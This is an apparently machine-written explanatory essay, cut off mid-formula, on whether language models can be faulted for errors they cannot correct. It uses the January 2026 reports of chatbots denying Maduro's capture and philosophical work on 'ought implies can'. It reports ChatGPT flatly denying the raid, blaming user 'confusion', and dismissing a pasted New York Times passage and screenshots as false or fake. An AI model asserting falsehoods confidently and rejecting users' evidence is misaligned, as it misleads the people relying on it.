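# Whether Language Models Should Be Judged for Errors They Cannot Correct Within a Context

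## What counts as an error a model cannot correct, and what judging it means

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its answers depend on its weights, which are numbers fixed by training that an ordinary conversation does not change, and on its context, which is all the text it can read while it replies, including its own earlier words. It may therefore be unable to avoid or repair some errors within one interaction. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether such an error is a fault, in what sense it is one, and whose fault it is.

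### The Maduro answers

Early on 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Later that morning, after Donald Trump had announced the capture, the magazine WIRED asked four AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free default versions of ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google), since most people use those, and added Perplexity, a search service that passes questions to models from several companies. Most of the details in the table come from *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026), a report on the test in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model has no training data.

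| Service | Model | Knowledge cutoff | Web search | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.1 | 30 September 2024 | Apparently none | Denied the capture |
| Perplexity | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear | Denied the capture |
| Claude | Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 for reliable knowledge; some data to July 2025 | Yes | Confirmed it |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 | January 2025 | Yes, with 15 sources cited | Confirmed it |

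Gemini's answer covered the American accusations of "narcoterrorism" and the military build-up before the raid, as well as the Venezuelan government's view that the operation was a pretext for taking the country's oil and minerals. ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's "confusion" to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity's answer, which was similar in tone, rejected the premise of the question and stated that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025".

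The published cutoffs do not all agree. For GPT-5.2, the newer ChatGPT model, Rzeczpospolita gives 31 August 2025, while *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), a report in the Spanish regional paper Levante-EMV, gives June 2024. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* confirms the July 2025 date for Sonnet 4.5. The disagreement matters little here because all these dates fall months before the raid. The models behind Claude and Gemini, like ChatGPT's, had not learned of the raid in training. They answered correctly because a search had put news reports into their contexts.

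WIRED called the denials "expected behavior", reasoning that a model cannot go beyond its training data. It quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, who repeated the point on his own site in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*: "Pure LLMs are inevitably stuck in the past". He argued that the denials, like other fabrications, occur because such models correlate words and have no stable picture of the world that they could revise.

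The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, a partner of the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), rejected that reading in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). It argued that if the cutoff had caused the error, ChatGPT would have kept giving the stale answer. But when retested on 5 January, two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered WIRED's question correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in those two days. The Tow Center therefore attributed the failure to the decision whether to search, which these services leave to automatic routing because live search takes time and computing power. Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which fits this account because, as the Tow Center understood it, the flag led the system to spend less computation on the question.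 The Tow Center called it a "product defect" when a company advertises live search and then fails to run it on a plain question about current events. It argued that calling this expected leaves users to anticipate a routing decision that they can neither see nor control.

The retest is good evidence that something besides the weights contributed to the denials, but weaker evidence that routing did. Marcus found ChatGPT already corrected a couple of hours after he read of the denials, and guessed that OpenAI's staff had patched that one problem by hand, but Levante-EMV reported denials for most of the day. Either a patch or a change in routing would have produced the right answer by 5 January, and both lie in the software around the model. WIRED and the Tow Center may not contradict each other, since a defect can be perfectly predictable. WIRED's phrase fits the model taken alone, while the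 Tow Center's fits the product that OpenAI sells.

Another case from the same week is harder to attribute to a missing search, because ChatGPT persisted in its error after the user had put the right answer in the context. On 6 January the philosopher Brian Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, described asking ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the prize. ChatGPT replied that she had not, and that he must be thinking of the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize. Earp then pasted in the sentence from the *New York Times* that mentioned her Nobel. ChatGPT called the passage "factually wrong" and recommended that the newspaper correct it. When users quoted by Levante-EMV supplied screenshots of news about the raid, ChatGPT likewise dismissed them as fakes.

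### How a model produces a reply

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model turns the tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through a fixed stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic with the model's weights. It then outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the context, and repeats the computation for the next one.

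If c is the context at the start, w the weights and y₁ to yₙ the tokens of the reply, the probability of that reply is

P(y₁, …, yₙ | c, w) = p(y₁ | c, w) × p(y₂ | c, y₁, w) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, w)

The same w appears in every factor. From one token to the next, only the text to the right of the bar changes, growing by one token each time. Usually w doesn't change between conversations either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that the great majority of providers don't change a version's weights after releasing it.

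New information can therefore reach a released model only through c, for example as a search result, a pasted newspaper article, or part of the system prompt, which the company places at the start of every conversation. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to a notice in the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 to comply with American export controls, and had restored it on 1 July. The notice gives these facts, adds that they postdate the model's training data, and tells Claude to confirm them if asked. Willison thought it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the episode. The same notice appears in a November 2026 prompt in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts*, and Haiku 4.5's training data end in July 2025. For at least one fact, adding a paragraph to the prompt made retraining unnecessary.

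### Six sources of error

Errors can enter this process at several points, and they do not all stand in the way of a correction to the same degree.

1. The information may be missing from both the weights and the context. Example: GPT-5.1, with data to September 2024 and no search results, has nothing from which to derive a capture in January 2026.
2. The splitting of text into tokens hides the letters. Example: a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry" because it receives one or more numbered chunks and no spelling.
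3. The model can do only so much computation per token, since each one gets a single pass through the same layers. Example: told to state the product of two eight-digit numbers at once, with no room for working, it gets the middle digits wrong.
4. The model cannot withdraw words that it has already emitted. Example: a reply opens with "No", reasons its way to yes, and can then only add a correction.
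5. Training instils habits of reply, above all in the later stage (post-training) in which a company adjusts the weights to favor some kinds of answer over others. Example: a model denies a reported event where it could have replied that it had no way to check.
6. Corrections disappear when the conversation ends. Example: a user persuades ChatGPT on Monday that Machado won the prize, and meets the same denial in a new conversation on Tuesday.

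Most of these limits apply only to particular set-ups. A search removes the first for many questions. A user can get around the second by typing the word with spaces between its letters. Many current models write out their working before they reply, which eases the third and fourth. Some products save notes from earlier chats and add them to the context of later ones, so a correction can survive even though the weights have not changed. Whether a model could have corrected an error therefore depends on which model it was, what text was in its context, and which tools it had.

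The causes also combine, and they are difficult to separate from outside. GPT-5.1's weights certainly lacked the information about Maduro. A habit of doubting dramatic political claims may also have contributed to the error. Levante-EMV reports, without naming a source, that developers have set rules to this effect to stop hoaxes. The fourth cause may have contributed too, since ChatGPT's reply opened with a flat denial, and it generated the rest, including the talk of sensational headlines, with that denial already in its context.

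### Not having the answer, and asserting a wrong one

Ignorance means lacking the right answer, while a false assertion states a wrong answer as true. In the Maduro case, missing information fully explains the ignorance but does not by itself explain the false assertion, because a system that lacks an answer can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know.

Anthropic asks its models to do this. The October 2025 prompt for Haiku 4.5, collected in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, says that Claude "neither agrees with nor denies" claims about events after its cutoff. Later versions keep the rule in slightly softer words and explain that the model cannot verify such claims without a search. These instructions don't prove that the models follow them. Perplexity's reply also shows that an answer can fall between the two categories. The CJR article concedes that the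 words "as of late 2025" make the reply technically accurate, but objects that the rest of it dismisses the question and implies that someone has misled the user.

Models differ widely in how often they abstain when they have no answer. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that locates the date when a model's knowledge of events ends, found that the rate at which models declined to answer questions about later events ranged from 13% (Gemma 3-4B) to 99% (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

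The paper attributes the spread to differences in post-training. A fine-tuned version of OLMo 2, an open model family, behaved more like the cautious end of that range. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that when researchers asked about the latest holders of recurring titles, the fine-tuned model declined 54% of the questions and failed to name a real title-holder in only 5%. A model that does not know the answer therefore does not necessarily assert a false one. But these comparisons are between models with different weights, so they do not establish that GPT-5.1 could have abstained on 3 January with the weights it had.

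But to abstain at the right moment, a model needs some sign that its knowledge has run out, and that sign can be badly wrong. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares the period in which models answer factual questions better than chance with the period for which they claim to have knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. For GPT-4o the gap was one quarter. Two Qwen models were near chance throughout and still claimed knowledge of events up to 2024. For models like these, false assertions might be nearly as hard to avoid as ignorance. The Maduro question was easier in one respect for a model whose prompt stated its cutoff and the current date, as Anthropic's prompts do, because the model could compare the two dates without any internal sign of what it didn't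 know.

### Inability and unused ability

An error shows strict inability if the model could not give the right answer or correct the error in that context, with the same tools, however it was prompted and however many times it tried. It shows unused ability if the model does not do so by default but can when prompted differently.

A model that lacks information can look the same from outside as one that has it but habitually denies it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a model that denied knowledge of any event from November 2023 onward, in line with its stated cutoff. When the researchers added a hint to the system prompt that its cutoff was in November 2023, the model produced information about the 15 November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which nobody had announced before 8 November. The information had been in the weights all along, so anyone who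 took the first denials at face value would have wrongly concluded that it was missing.

This makes strict inability hard to prove, because it is a claim about every prompt and a tester can try only some of them. Missing information is the easiest case, since dates can settle it, although according to the same paper a model's real cutoff may fall a few months after the stated one. GPT-5.1's cutoff came fifteen months before the raid, so there is no serious doubt that it lacked the information. Repeated attempts can also make luck look like ability. Suppose a model without any news of the raid confirmed it by chance in one reply out of twenty. The probability of at least one confirmation in twenty attempts would then be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. It would be odd to call that an ability, so on questions with only two possible answers the definition has to mean success more reliable than guessing.

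How to classify the Maduro case depends mostly on the words "with the same tools". GPT-5.1 without search was strictly unable to report the capture from what it had. If the Tow Center is right about the cause, ChatGPT had a search tool that the routing could have switched on, so it had an ability that it did not use. Earp's exchange concerns repairing an error rather than avoiding one. ChatGPT was given the correction and rejected it. One failed attempt at persuasion cannot show whether some other wording would have worked, but experiments on self-correction address that kind of question.

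### Four senses of judging

People who ask whether a model should be judged for such errors may be asking about scoring its output, finding a fault in it, assigning blame, or requiring compensation. A stopped station clock illustrates all four. A passenger who notes that the clock is ten minutes slow has scored its output, and one who complains that a station clock ought to show the right time has found a fault. Hardly anyone would blame the clock, though people might blame the person who was supposed to service it. The railway may have to compensate travelers who missed a train, even if it serviced the clock on schedule.

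Scoring a language model's output requires only the output and a correct answer to compare it with, so the score doesn't show what the model could have done. Some scoring rules also treat "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer. Compared with the correct answer, ChatGPT's denial was wrong, and so was Perplexity's, apart from its dated clause.

A fault is a failure to meet a standard that applies to whatever is being judged, whether or not it deserves blame. To find a fault, someone has to know the correct answer, name the standard, and say why it applies. "Do not assert what is false" and "do not assert what you have no evidence for" are different standards, and the denial of the raid seems to break the first more plainly than the second, since a model with no news after 2024 had some reason to think Maduro was still in office. Which standard applies also depends on what is being judged.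 The Tow Center applied the standard that a product should do what its maker advertises, which suits ChatGPT as a service but would make little sense for a set of weights.

Blaming someone for a failure means holding it against them, which goes further than noting that they missed a standard. An excuse removes the blame without making the error correct. For example, most people wouldn't blame someone for repeating a wrong train time from an official timetable, even though the time they gave was still wrong. People disagree about whether a language model can be blamed at all, or needs excusing.

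Liability means that someone must answer legally for a harm, usually by paying for it. A company can be liable even when no individual did anything blameworthy, and courts and tribunals have begun to deal with false statements by chatbots. Nothing in the reports of 3 January suggests that anyone sued over the denials. Still, "product defect" sounds like a legal term and suggests that OpenAI and Perplexity may be responsible, whereas "expected behavior" sounds more like an excuse.

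### Four views of the same denial

People take four main positions on errors of this kind. Some hold that no one can be faulted for what they could not avoid, because ought implies can (no one is required to do what they are unable to do). They would not fault GPT-5.1 for its ignorance, but would ask whether it could have avoided the denial. Others hold that a false assertion violates the standard for assertions regardless of what its source was able to do, so inability may excuse ChatGPT's denial but cannot make it correct. A third group thinks a language model can no more be at fault than a station clock can, and that the people and companies who build and deploy it are responsible for what it produces. A fourth group would judge a model by the options it had. Without a search, it could not have reported the capture, but it may have been able to run the search or decline to answer.

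## The view that no one can be faulted for what they could not avoid

People who excuse GPT-5.1 for lacking information about Maduro's capture usually do so because it could not have had that information.

1. A model is at fault for an error only if it had a duty to avoid or correct that error.
2. No one has a duty to do what they are unable to do.
3. In that context, the model was unable to avoid or correct the error.
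4. So the model was not at fault.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The premise that the model could not avoid the error is a factual claim about a particular model in a particular set-up. It is false if the model had the ability to avoid the error but did not use it. It also has to be true of the specific error being judged. GPT-5.1 without search could not have reported the capture, but anyone who wants to excuse its denial has to show that it also could not have declined to answer.

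The first premise counts a failure as a fault only if the standard was a duty. People who think an assertion can break a standard blamelessly reject this premise. Most of the philosophical dispute, though, is about the middle principle, that "ought" implies "can".

### Ought implies can

Philosophers usually credit Immanuel Kant with the principle that "ought" implies "can", and an old Latin motto expresses the same idea, that no one is bound to do the impossible. In *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, Bradley (2024) sets out two arguments for it. One comes from R. M. Hare, who imagined a gale driving him onto the French coast. He can't control where he lands, so he can't sensibly deliberate about whether to land in France, and Hare thought this also rules out asking whether he ought to. In the other, from David Copp, Aurelia sees a man drowning, but sharks would attack her before she could save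 him. She does not seem to be morally required to rescue him, and the obvious explanation is that she can't.

Hare's point also applies to instructions for a model. "Report today's news correctly" gives no guidance to a model without search. Such a model may at least be able to follow the rule in Anthropic's prompts to neither agree with nor deny claims about events after the cutoff.

This view depends heavily on what counts as being able. Mizrahi, in *Does 'ought' imply 'can' from an epistemic point of view?*, takes the principle to require both a specific ability and an opportunity. A kleptomaniac may be able to refrain from stealing in general, but not in a department store with the goods in front of her. ChatGPT reported the capture correctly on 5 January after searching the web, so it had the general ability to report recent news. On the morning of the raid, without search results, it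 had no opportunity to use that ability.

Mizrahi also reports an argument by Anandi Hattiangadi against the idea that people ought to believe every truth. Some truths are so complex that no human being could believe them, so if ought implies can, no one has a duty to believe them. By similar reasoning, a model would not be at fault for getting the middle digits wrong when a user demands the product of two eight-digit numbers without intermediate steps.

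### Alston's argument and the doxastic puzzle

The principle that "ought" implies "can" is hard to reconcile with any duty to believe something, because people do not choose their beliefs as they choose to open a door. In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, the philosopher William Alston (1985) argued that a duty to believe something here and now would require the power to believe it at will, and that people seldom or never have this power. When he saw a car coming down the street, for example, he could not decide to disbelieve in it. Alston thought that a general with poor information about the enemy's positions chooses only a working assumption, even if he seems to choose a belief.

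Alston returned to the subject in 1988, and Oliveira, in *Evading the Doxastic Puzzle by Deflating Epistemic Normativity*, treats that later paper as the classic source of a puzzle about belief ("doxastic" means having to do with belief). The puzzle consists of three claims that each seem true:

- **Doxastic deontology:** sometimes a person ought to believe something, disbelieve it, or suspend judgment about it.
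- **Ought implies can:** if doing something is not within a person's effective control at a given time, it is false at that time that they ought to do it.
- **Doxastic involuntarism:** believing, disbelieving and suspending judgment are never within a person's effective control.

Three claims cannot all be true: that there are truths about what people ought to believe, that people do not control their beliefs (involuntarism), and that ought implies can. Suppose that a juror ought now to believe that the defendant is guilty. If she does not control her belief, and ought implies can, then it is false that she ought to believe it. Sharon Ryan and Matthias Steup, among others, argue that people control their beliefs well enough for duties to apply. Ernest Sosa and David Papineau deny that there are, strictly speaking, any truths about what people ought to believe. Peter Graham and Conor McHugh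 reject the principle that ought implies can. Bradley reports that Alston kept the principle and gave up duties to believe.

For a language model, the puzzle bears more directly on ignorance than on false assertion. A person who cannot help believing that Maduro is in office can still keep quiet about it, because people control their speech even when they do not control their beliefs. Whether GPT-5.1 could have held back its denial is a separate question from whether it could have known better. In *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, Vranas (2018) points out that almost every published version of the principle concerns obligations to act, not obligations to feel, though he thinks that its spirit covers feelings too. Asserting is an action, so the principle covers assertions without this extension, provided that a model's replies count as assertions.

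Showing that models in some sense choose their outputs would not be enough to defend duties to believe. Côté-Bouchard (2019), in *"Ought" implies "can" against epistemic deontologism*, argues that such duties would conflict with the principle that ought implies can even if belief were voluntary, because a person may be unable to hold a belief that is justified for them. He concludes that at least one of three claims must be true: ought does not imply can, calling a belief justified is not a claim about what anyone ought to believe, or such claims lack the unconditional authority that moral claims seem to have.

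Mizrahi rejects the principle for beliefs, using an example adapted from the film *The Next Three Days*. A court convicts Lara of murder on compelling evidence, including fingerprints, DNA and an eyewitness. Mizrahi holds that her husband John ought to believe she is guilty, though he cannot. In its exchange with Earp, ChatGPT similarly rejected good evidence of Machado's Nobel Peace Prize. If Mizrahi is right about John, then the model ought to have accepted the correction even if it was incapable of doing so. But Mizrahi explains John's inability by his reasons for doubt, which come from years of marriage. This weakens the example, because the better those reasons are, the less clear it is that John ought to believe Lara is guilty.

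### Believers who could do no better

Alston thought that people could be to blame for a belief even if they had no direct control over it. No one can lose weight just by deciding to, but people may still be to blame for being overweight if they could have eaten less or exercised more. Similarly, people can influence their beliefs indirectly, by checking whether they have considered all the evidence or by training themselves to be warier of gossip. Under Alston's test, people are to blame for a belief if they neglected an intellectual duty earlier and would not hold the belief now had they fulfilled it, because they would have formed different habits or found contrary evidence.

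He then described two people who pass the test but whose beliefs are poorly grounded. One grew up in an isolated community where everyone accepts the traditions as authoritative. The traditions concern distant events that he cannot check, and he has never met anything that casts doubt on them. The other is a college student who reads Locke and concludes that Locke thought everything is a matter of opinion. He worked hard enough but cannot follow abstract reasoning. Alston held that both are blameless, but that such people may believe things for "outrageously bad reasons".

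Like the isolated believer, a model depends on what other people supplied. It did even less to form its own habits, since there was no time before its training when it could have prepared itself better. The likeness weakens once a conversation starts, because a user can put contrary evidence in the context, as Earp did. Models can also carry out versions of some of the checks Alston lists within a single reply. A model with search can look up a claim, and many models can review their reasoning before they answer.

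Alston's student is closer to a model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry", since trying harder to count may not help the model. Spacing out the letters often does help, but the student has no similar remedy for misreading Locke.

Alvin Goldman's benighted believer has a bad method. Mattey, in *Reliabilism*, a set of lecture notes on a paper that Goldman published in 1988, describes him as a member of a pre-scientific culture with no notion of statistics or experiment. He makes predictions by a method that his culture approves, such as astrology. Goldman thought that the resulting beliefs lack strong justification, which requires a method that really is suitable, but can have weak justification, which amounts to blamelessness. He gave four conditions that together suffice for a badly formed belief to be blameless:

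1. The method that produced the belief is unreliable.
2. The believer does not believe that it is unreliable.
3. The believer has no reliable way of telling that it is unreliable.
4. No process that the believer thinks reliable would, if used, lead them to believe that the method is unreliable.

Goldman argued that the believer might not discover astrology's failures by counting how often the astrologers turn out to be right, because they may have ways of explaining away their failures that the believer is in no position to expose. Goldman also disagreed that better methods are available to anyone, however backward the culture. He conceded that "available" is vague, but thought that in any normal sense of the word, nothing available to this believer would have exposed astrology.

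Llama-3.3-70B, whose output overstated how recent its knowledge was, may come close to meeting these conditions for questions about 2022. A model whose prompt states its cutoff and the current date probably does not meet them, since it can compare the two. A working search tool would also give it a way to find out. The vagueness that Goldman conceded also applies to tools. If a search tool exists but the company's software does not switch it on, it is unclear whether the tool was available to the model. Two of the conditions also concern what the believer believes, and philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything.

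Lisa Bortolotti, a philosopher who works on delusion and memory, calls a false or irrational belief epistemically innocent if it brings a significant epistemic benefit and no less faulty belief with that benefit was available. "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge, so the benefit might be that the belief helps the person gain or keep true beliefs. Calling a belief innocent in this sense claims more for it than blamelessness, but does not mean that the belief is a good one. Philosophers have applied the notion to delusions, distorted memories and the explanations that people make up for their own behavior.

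A better belief can be unavailable to a person because they lack the information behind it, cannot bear to accept it, or find it incredible as an explanation. GPT-5.1's lack of news about the raid fits the first case. The Machado exchange looks more like a failure to find the truth credible.

The benefit of the denial is harder to identify. A habit of doubting dramatic political claims might protect users from hoaxes in general, but it did not help the people who asked about Venezuela. A reply that GPT-5.1 could not confirm the report would have protected users from hoaxes equally well. If GPT-5.1 could have given that reply, its denial was not epistemically innocent.

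### Errors caused by the form of the task

Another defense draws on how psychologists test people. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish performance, how closely a system's behavior meets the standard of success on a task, from competence, its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because she is nervous, and another may fail to solve a problem in her head but solve it immediately with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" when researchers assume that a model's failure always shows a lack of competence.

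Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

In another dispute, models matched people on letter puzzles (if ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?) but did worse when the experimenters shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, and that the models counted badly without a tool for running code.

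Sometimes too little computation prevents a correct answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat part of its internal processing a variable number of times before answering. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With the same weights, it favored "jars" after few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

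These findings support the claim of inability less than they seem to. The principle that ought implies can excuses a model that lacked an ability, but Millière and Rathkopf's point is that a model may have had the ability and failed to show it. Many of their cases are of this second kind, so the principle does not cover them. These cases do count against inferring general incompetence from a wrong answer. Millière and Rathkopf are writing about how to research models fairly, and any lesson about fault is an extension of their work.

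The extension is also limited because Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the competence under test. Counting, for example, is independent of analogical reasoning, but a habit of denying unfamiliar news is not independent of the ability to recognize that one lacks information. The habit therefore can't excuse errors when people are judging that ability.

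### When the inability is someone's own doing

Inability is a poor excuse for people who brought it on themselves. Bradley discusses a student who promised a paper by 9 a.m. and went to the movies the night before. At 8:57 he tells his professor that he has no obligation to hand it in, because he can't, and ought implies can, but hardly anyone would excuse him.

Andrew Bassford deals with such cases by weakening the principle to "ought implies can or could have". The student could have written the paper the day before, so he still had a duty to hand it in. Bradley instead keeps an exception for people who are to blame for their own inability, and derives it from the idea that people are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. It was foreseeable that if the student went to the movies, he would have no paper to hand in and would miss the deadline, so he is to blame for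 missing it.

A model did not choose its training data or its cutoff, and in many products it does not control whether a search runs. To the extent that these caused the error, the model did not create its own inability, so its excuse stands, though the company that made the choices may have no such excuse. Within a single reply, however, a model can cause its own inability to correct an error. If it opens with "No" before it has done any working, for example, it cannot later withdraw the word. A defender of the excuse then has to show that the model could not have begun differently, which will often be hard for models that can work through a question before they reply.

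### Three senses of "ought"

A further objection is that ought implies can is true for some uses of "ought" and false for others. Bradley starts from a standard theory in linguistics, on which "S ought to do A" means that S does A in all the best possibilities under consideration. If B is the set of those best possibilities and C is the set of possibilities that S can bring about, then ought implies can in a given conversation exactly when

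B ⊆ C

that is, when every member of B is also in C. Which possibilities people have under consideration depends partly on the purpose of their conversation, and Bradley distinguishes three purposes. The last column of the table applies his distinctions to GPT-5.1 without search.

| Sense of "ought" | Purpose | Does it imply "can"? | The student at 8:57 | GPT-5.1 and the capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
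| Ideal | Saying what would be best | No | He ought to hand in the paper | It ought to have reported the capture |
| Deliberative | Deciding or advising what to do | Yes | It is false that he ought to hand it in, since he can't | It is false that it ought to have reported the capture |
| Blame-related (Bradley's "hypological") | Giving praise or blame | Yes, unless the agent is to blame for the inability | He ought to hand it in, because he is to blame for not having it | It is false that it ought to have reported the capture, unless it was to blame for its lack of information |

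A student who had no paper because he had been in a coma for the past month would get a different verdict only in the last row, where he would have an excuse. Bradley reverses the blame-related claim in his introduction, apparently by mistake. The table uses the version he defends with examples and repeats in his conclusion.

If Bradley is right, the argument at the start of this section works only when "duty" has the same sense throughout. In the ideal sense it fails, because there can be ideals that no one is able to meet. Richard Feldman's example is that teachers ought to explain things clearly, even incompetent teachers who cannot. One could likewise say that a question-answering service ought to answer correctly. In the blame-related sense the argument succeeds for a model that did not cause its own inability, but it shows only that the model is not to blame. Bradley makes the same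 reply to Alston, that even if a man could not have believed otherwise, it may still be true that ideally he ought to have.

Defenders of the argument can answer that they never used "duty" to mean an ideal. Oliveira calls an "ought" evaluative if it only ranks a state of affairs by some standard, as in "The clock ought to strike on the quarter hour". He calls it prescriptive if it requires something of someone, as in "Wealthy Americans ought to donate to Oxfam". If every claim about what people ought to believe is evaluative, and "ought implies can" applies only to prescriptive claims, then the three claims of the doxastic puzzle are consistent after all.

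Oliveira argues that this solution has a drawback. Suppose people are required to do whatever they have most reason to do. If no one is ever required to believe anything, then no one ever has most reason to believe anything, or even to suspend judgment. He thinks the best explanation is that there are no reasons for belief, in the sense in which there are reasons for action, because it would be odd if people always had some reasons for belief but those reasons were never strong enough. He is willing to accept this, and suggests that people could go on talking about evidence without treating it as a reason in that sense. On the same reading, "ChatGPT ought to have reported the capture" can be true in the way the sentence about the clock is true, and a defender of the argument can accept it while still denying that the model failed in a duty.

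## The view that an error breaks the standard even when no one is to blame

Suppose GPT-5.1 could neither have known of Maduro's capture nor have avoided denying it. Many philosophers in epistemology (the theory of knowledge) defend a view on which the denial was still a bad assertion. On this view, a standard such as "assert only what you have good grounds for" applies to whoever makes an assertion, and inability affects only whether the speaker is to blame.

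Timothy Williamson holds a demanding version of this view. He thinks people should believe only what they know, and he defends a similar rule for assertion. A brain in a vat could have exactly the experiences of a person with a body, believe that it has hands, and have no way to find out that it is wrong. Williamson thinks this brain breaks the rule blamelessly, because it formed its belief just as a sensible person would. Defenders of the view can therefore call a belief or an assertion defective without blaming anyone for it. But they have to explain why a standard should apply to someone who cannot meet it.

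### Standards that no human being can meet

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Jennifer Carr defends standards that are far out of human reach. These are norms for perfectly rational believers, who see every logical consequence of what they believe and never forget any evidence. Carr thinks these norms apply to actual people, who fail to satisfy them.

One of Carr's examples is somatoparaphrenia, the delusion that one's own arm or leg belongs to someone else. Patients who are shown proof that the limb is theirs invent elaborate stories about whose it is. In an obvious sense they cannot form the right belief, but most people would still call their belief irrational. She adds that in a weaker sense they can form the right belief, since they understand what a limb is and what it means for one to be theirs. So the example counts against strong versions of "ought implies can" but not weak ones.

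Carr uses the same linguistic theory as Bradley to explain how a standard can require more than a person is able to do. On this theory, people ought to do whatever is best among the possibilities under consideration. Suppose Kerry's library books are due at 6 p.m., but it is 5:40 and she is an hour away. She ought to return the books by six. Given where she is, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true and rely on the library's rules, but only the second takes her distance from the library as fixed. Similarly, people ought never to forget their evidence, but if they have forgotten some, they ought to fit their confidence to what they remember.

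Carr also uses the library example to answer the complaint that a standard no one meets is useless. A rule that people cannot follow can come with further rules that they can. Borrowers who miss the due date must pay a fine, and those who don't pay must take calls from the collections agency.

Carr's ideal does not include knowing everything, because she thinks no acceptable rule could require it. Suppose a parcel is in Leeds and a customer is uncertain whether it is. A rule to believe every truth would require the customer to believe both that the parcel is in Leeds and that she is uncertain about it. Once she believed the first, the second would be false. Even by Carr's standards, then, GPT-5.1's ignorance of the raid was not a failure of rationality, and any fault was in the denial.

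### Duties that come with a role

Richard Feldman offers a different defense, based on a distinction between two kinds of obligation. Wrenn's *Why There are no Epistemic Duties* explains that people have a "responsibility obligation" to do something if they would be blameworthy for failing to do it, so these obligations cover only what people can control. A "role obligation" comes with a position, such as parent, teacher or cyclist, and remains even when the person cannot fulfill it. For example, a teacher ought to explain things clearly, and one who cannot is still subject to that obligation and is simply a bad teacher. Feldman thinks that everyone occupies the role of believer, and that performing it well means following the evidence rather than one's wishes or fears.

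Wrenn finds Feldman's account close to circular. Feldman needs to say what believing well is without mentioning duties to believe. Defining it as "following the evidence" may not avoid mentioning them, because the most obvious way to tell evidence from other information is that evidence creates such duties. *On the Role of Knowers and Corresponding Epistemic Role Oughts* makes the more basic objection that there is no role of believer, and attaches the duties to the role of knower instead.

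Neither objection has much force when the role is an ordinary job. If a shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries, it is easy to say what doing that job well involves: giving customers answers they can plan around. The standard depends on the job, so the same model would break no rule by inventing a delivery date in a short story. Wrenn's own theory is harder to extend to models. He argues that supposed duties to believe are really moral duties, based on the importance of helping people achieve their ends. If he is right, a model could have such duties only if it could have moral ones.

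### Norms without voluntary control

Alston's argument against duties to believe relied on the fact that people cannot believe things at will. In *Epistemic norms without voluntary control* (2009), Chuard and Southwood reply that the argument contains "a very simple mistake" that its many critics had overlooked. Bradley lists Chuard and Southwood among the recent defenders of "ought implies can".

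One way to keep both the principle and the norms is to separate ability from voluntary control. People who see rain through the window can form the belief their evidence supports, and they do, although they did not choose it and could not have chosen otherwise. *Epistemic Deontology and Voluntariness* (2012) likewise accepts that beliefs are not voluntary in any interesting sense, but finds no apparent reason to think that telling people what they ought to believe presupposes that beliefs are voluntary.

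If this is right, a norm can apply to a model's words without proof that the model chooses them, as long as the model can produce replies that meet the norm. This does not answer Côté-Bouchard's case against duties to believe, which does not depend on voluntary control. It also does not cover errors that a model could not avoid, and for those, defenders of this view have to rely on something like Carr's account or Feldman's.

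### Judging replies without assuming beliefs

These theories are mostly about believers, and it is controversial whether language models believe anything. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, avoids the question by assessing what models write. If a reply functions as a claim to knowledge, DeVilling treats it as one, whatever is going on inside the model. The test is whether the firmness of the reply matches the evidence that the system has:

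Φ = E[confidence] / E[evidence support]

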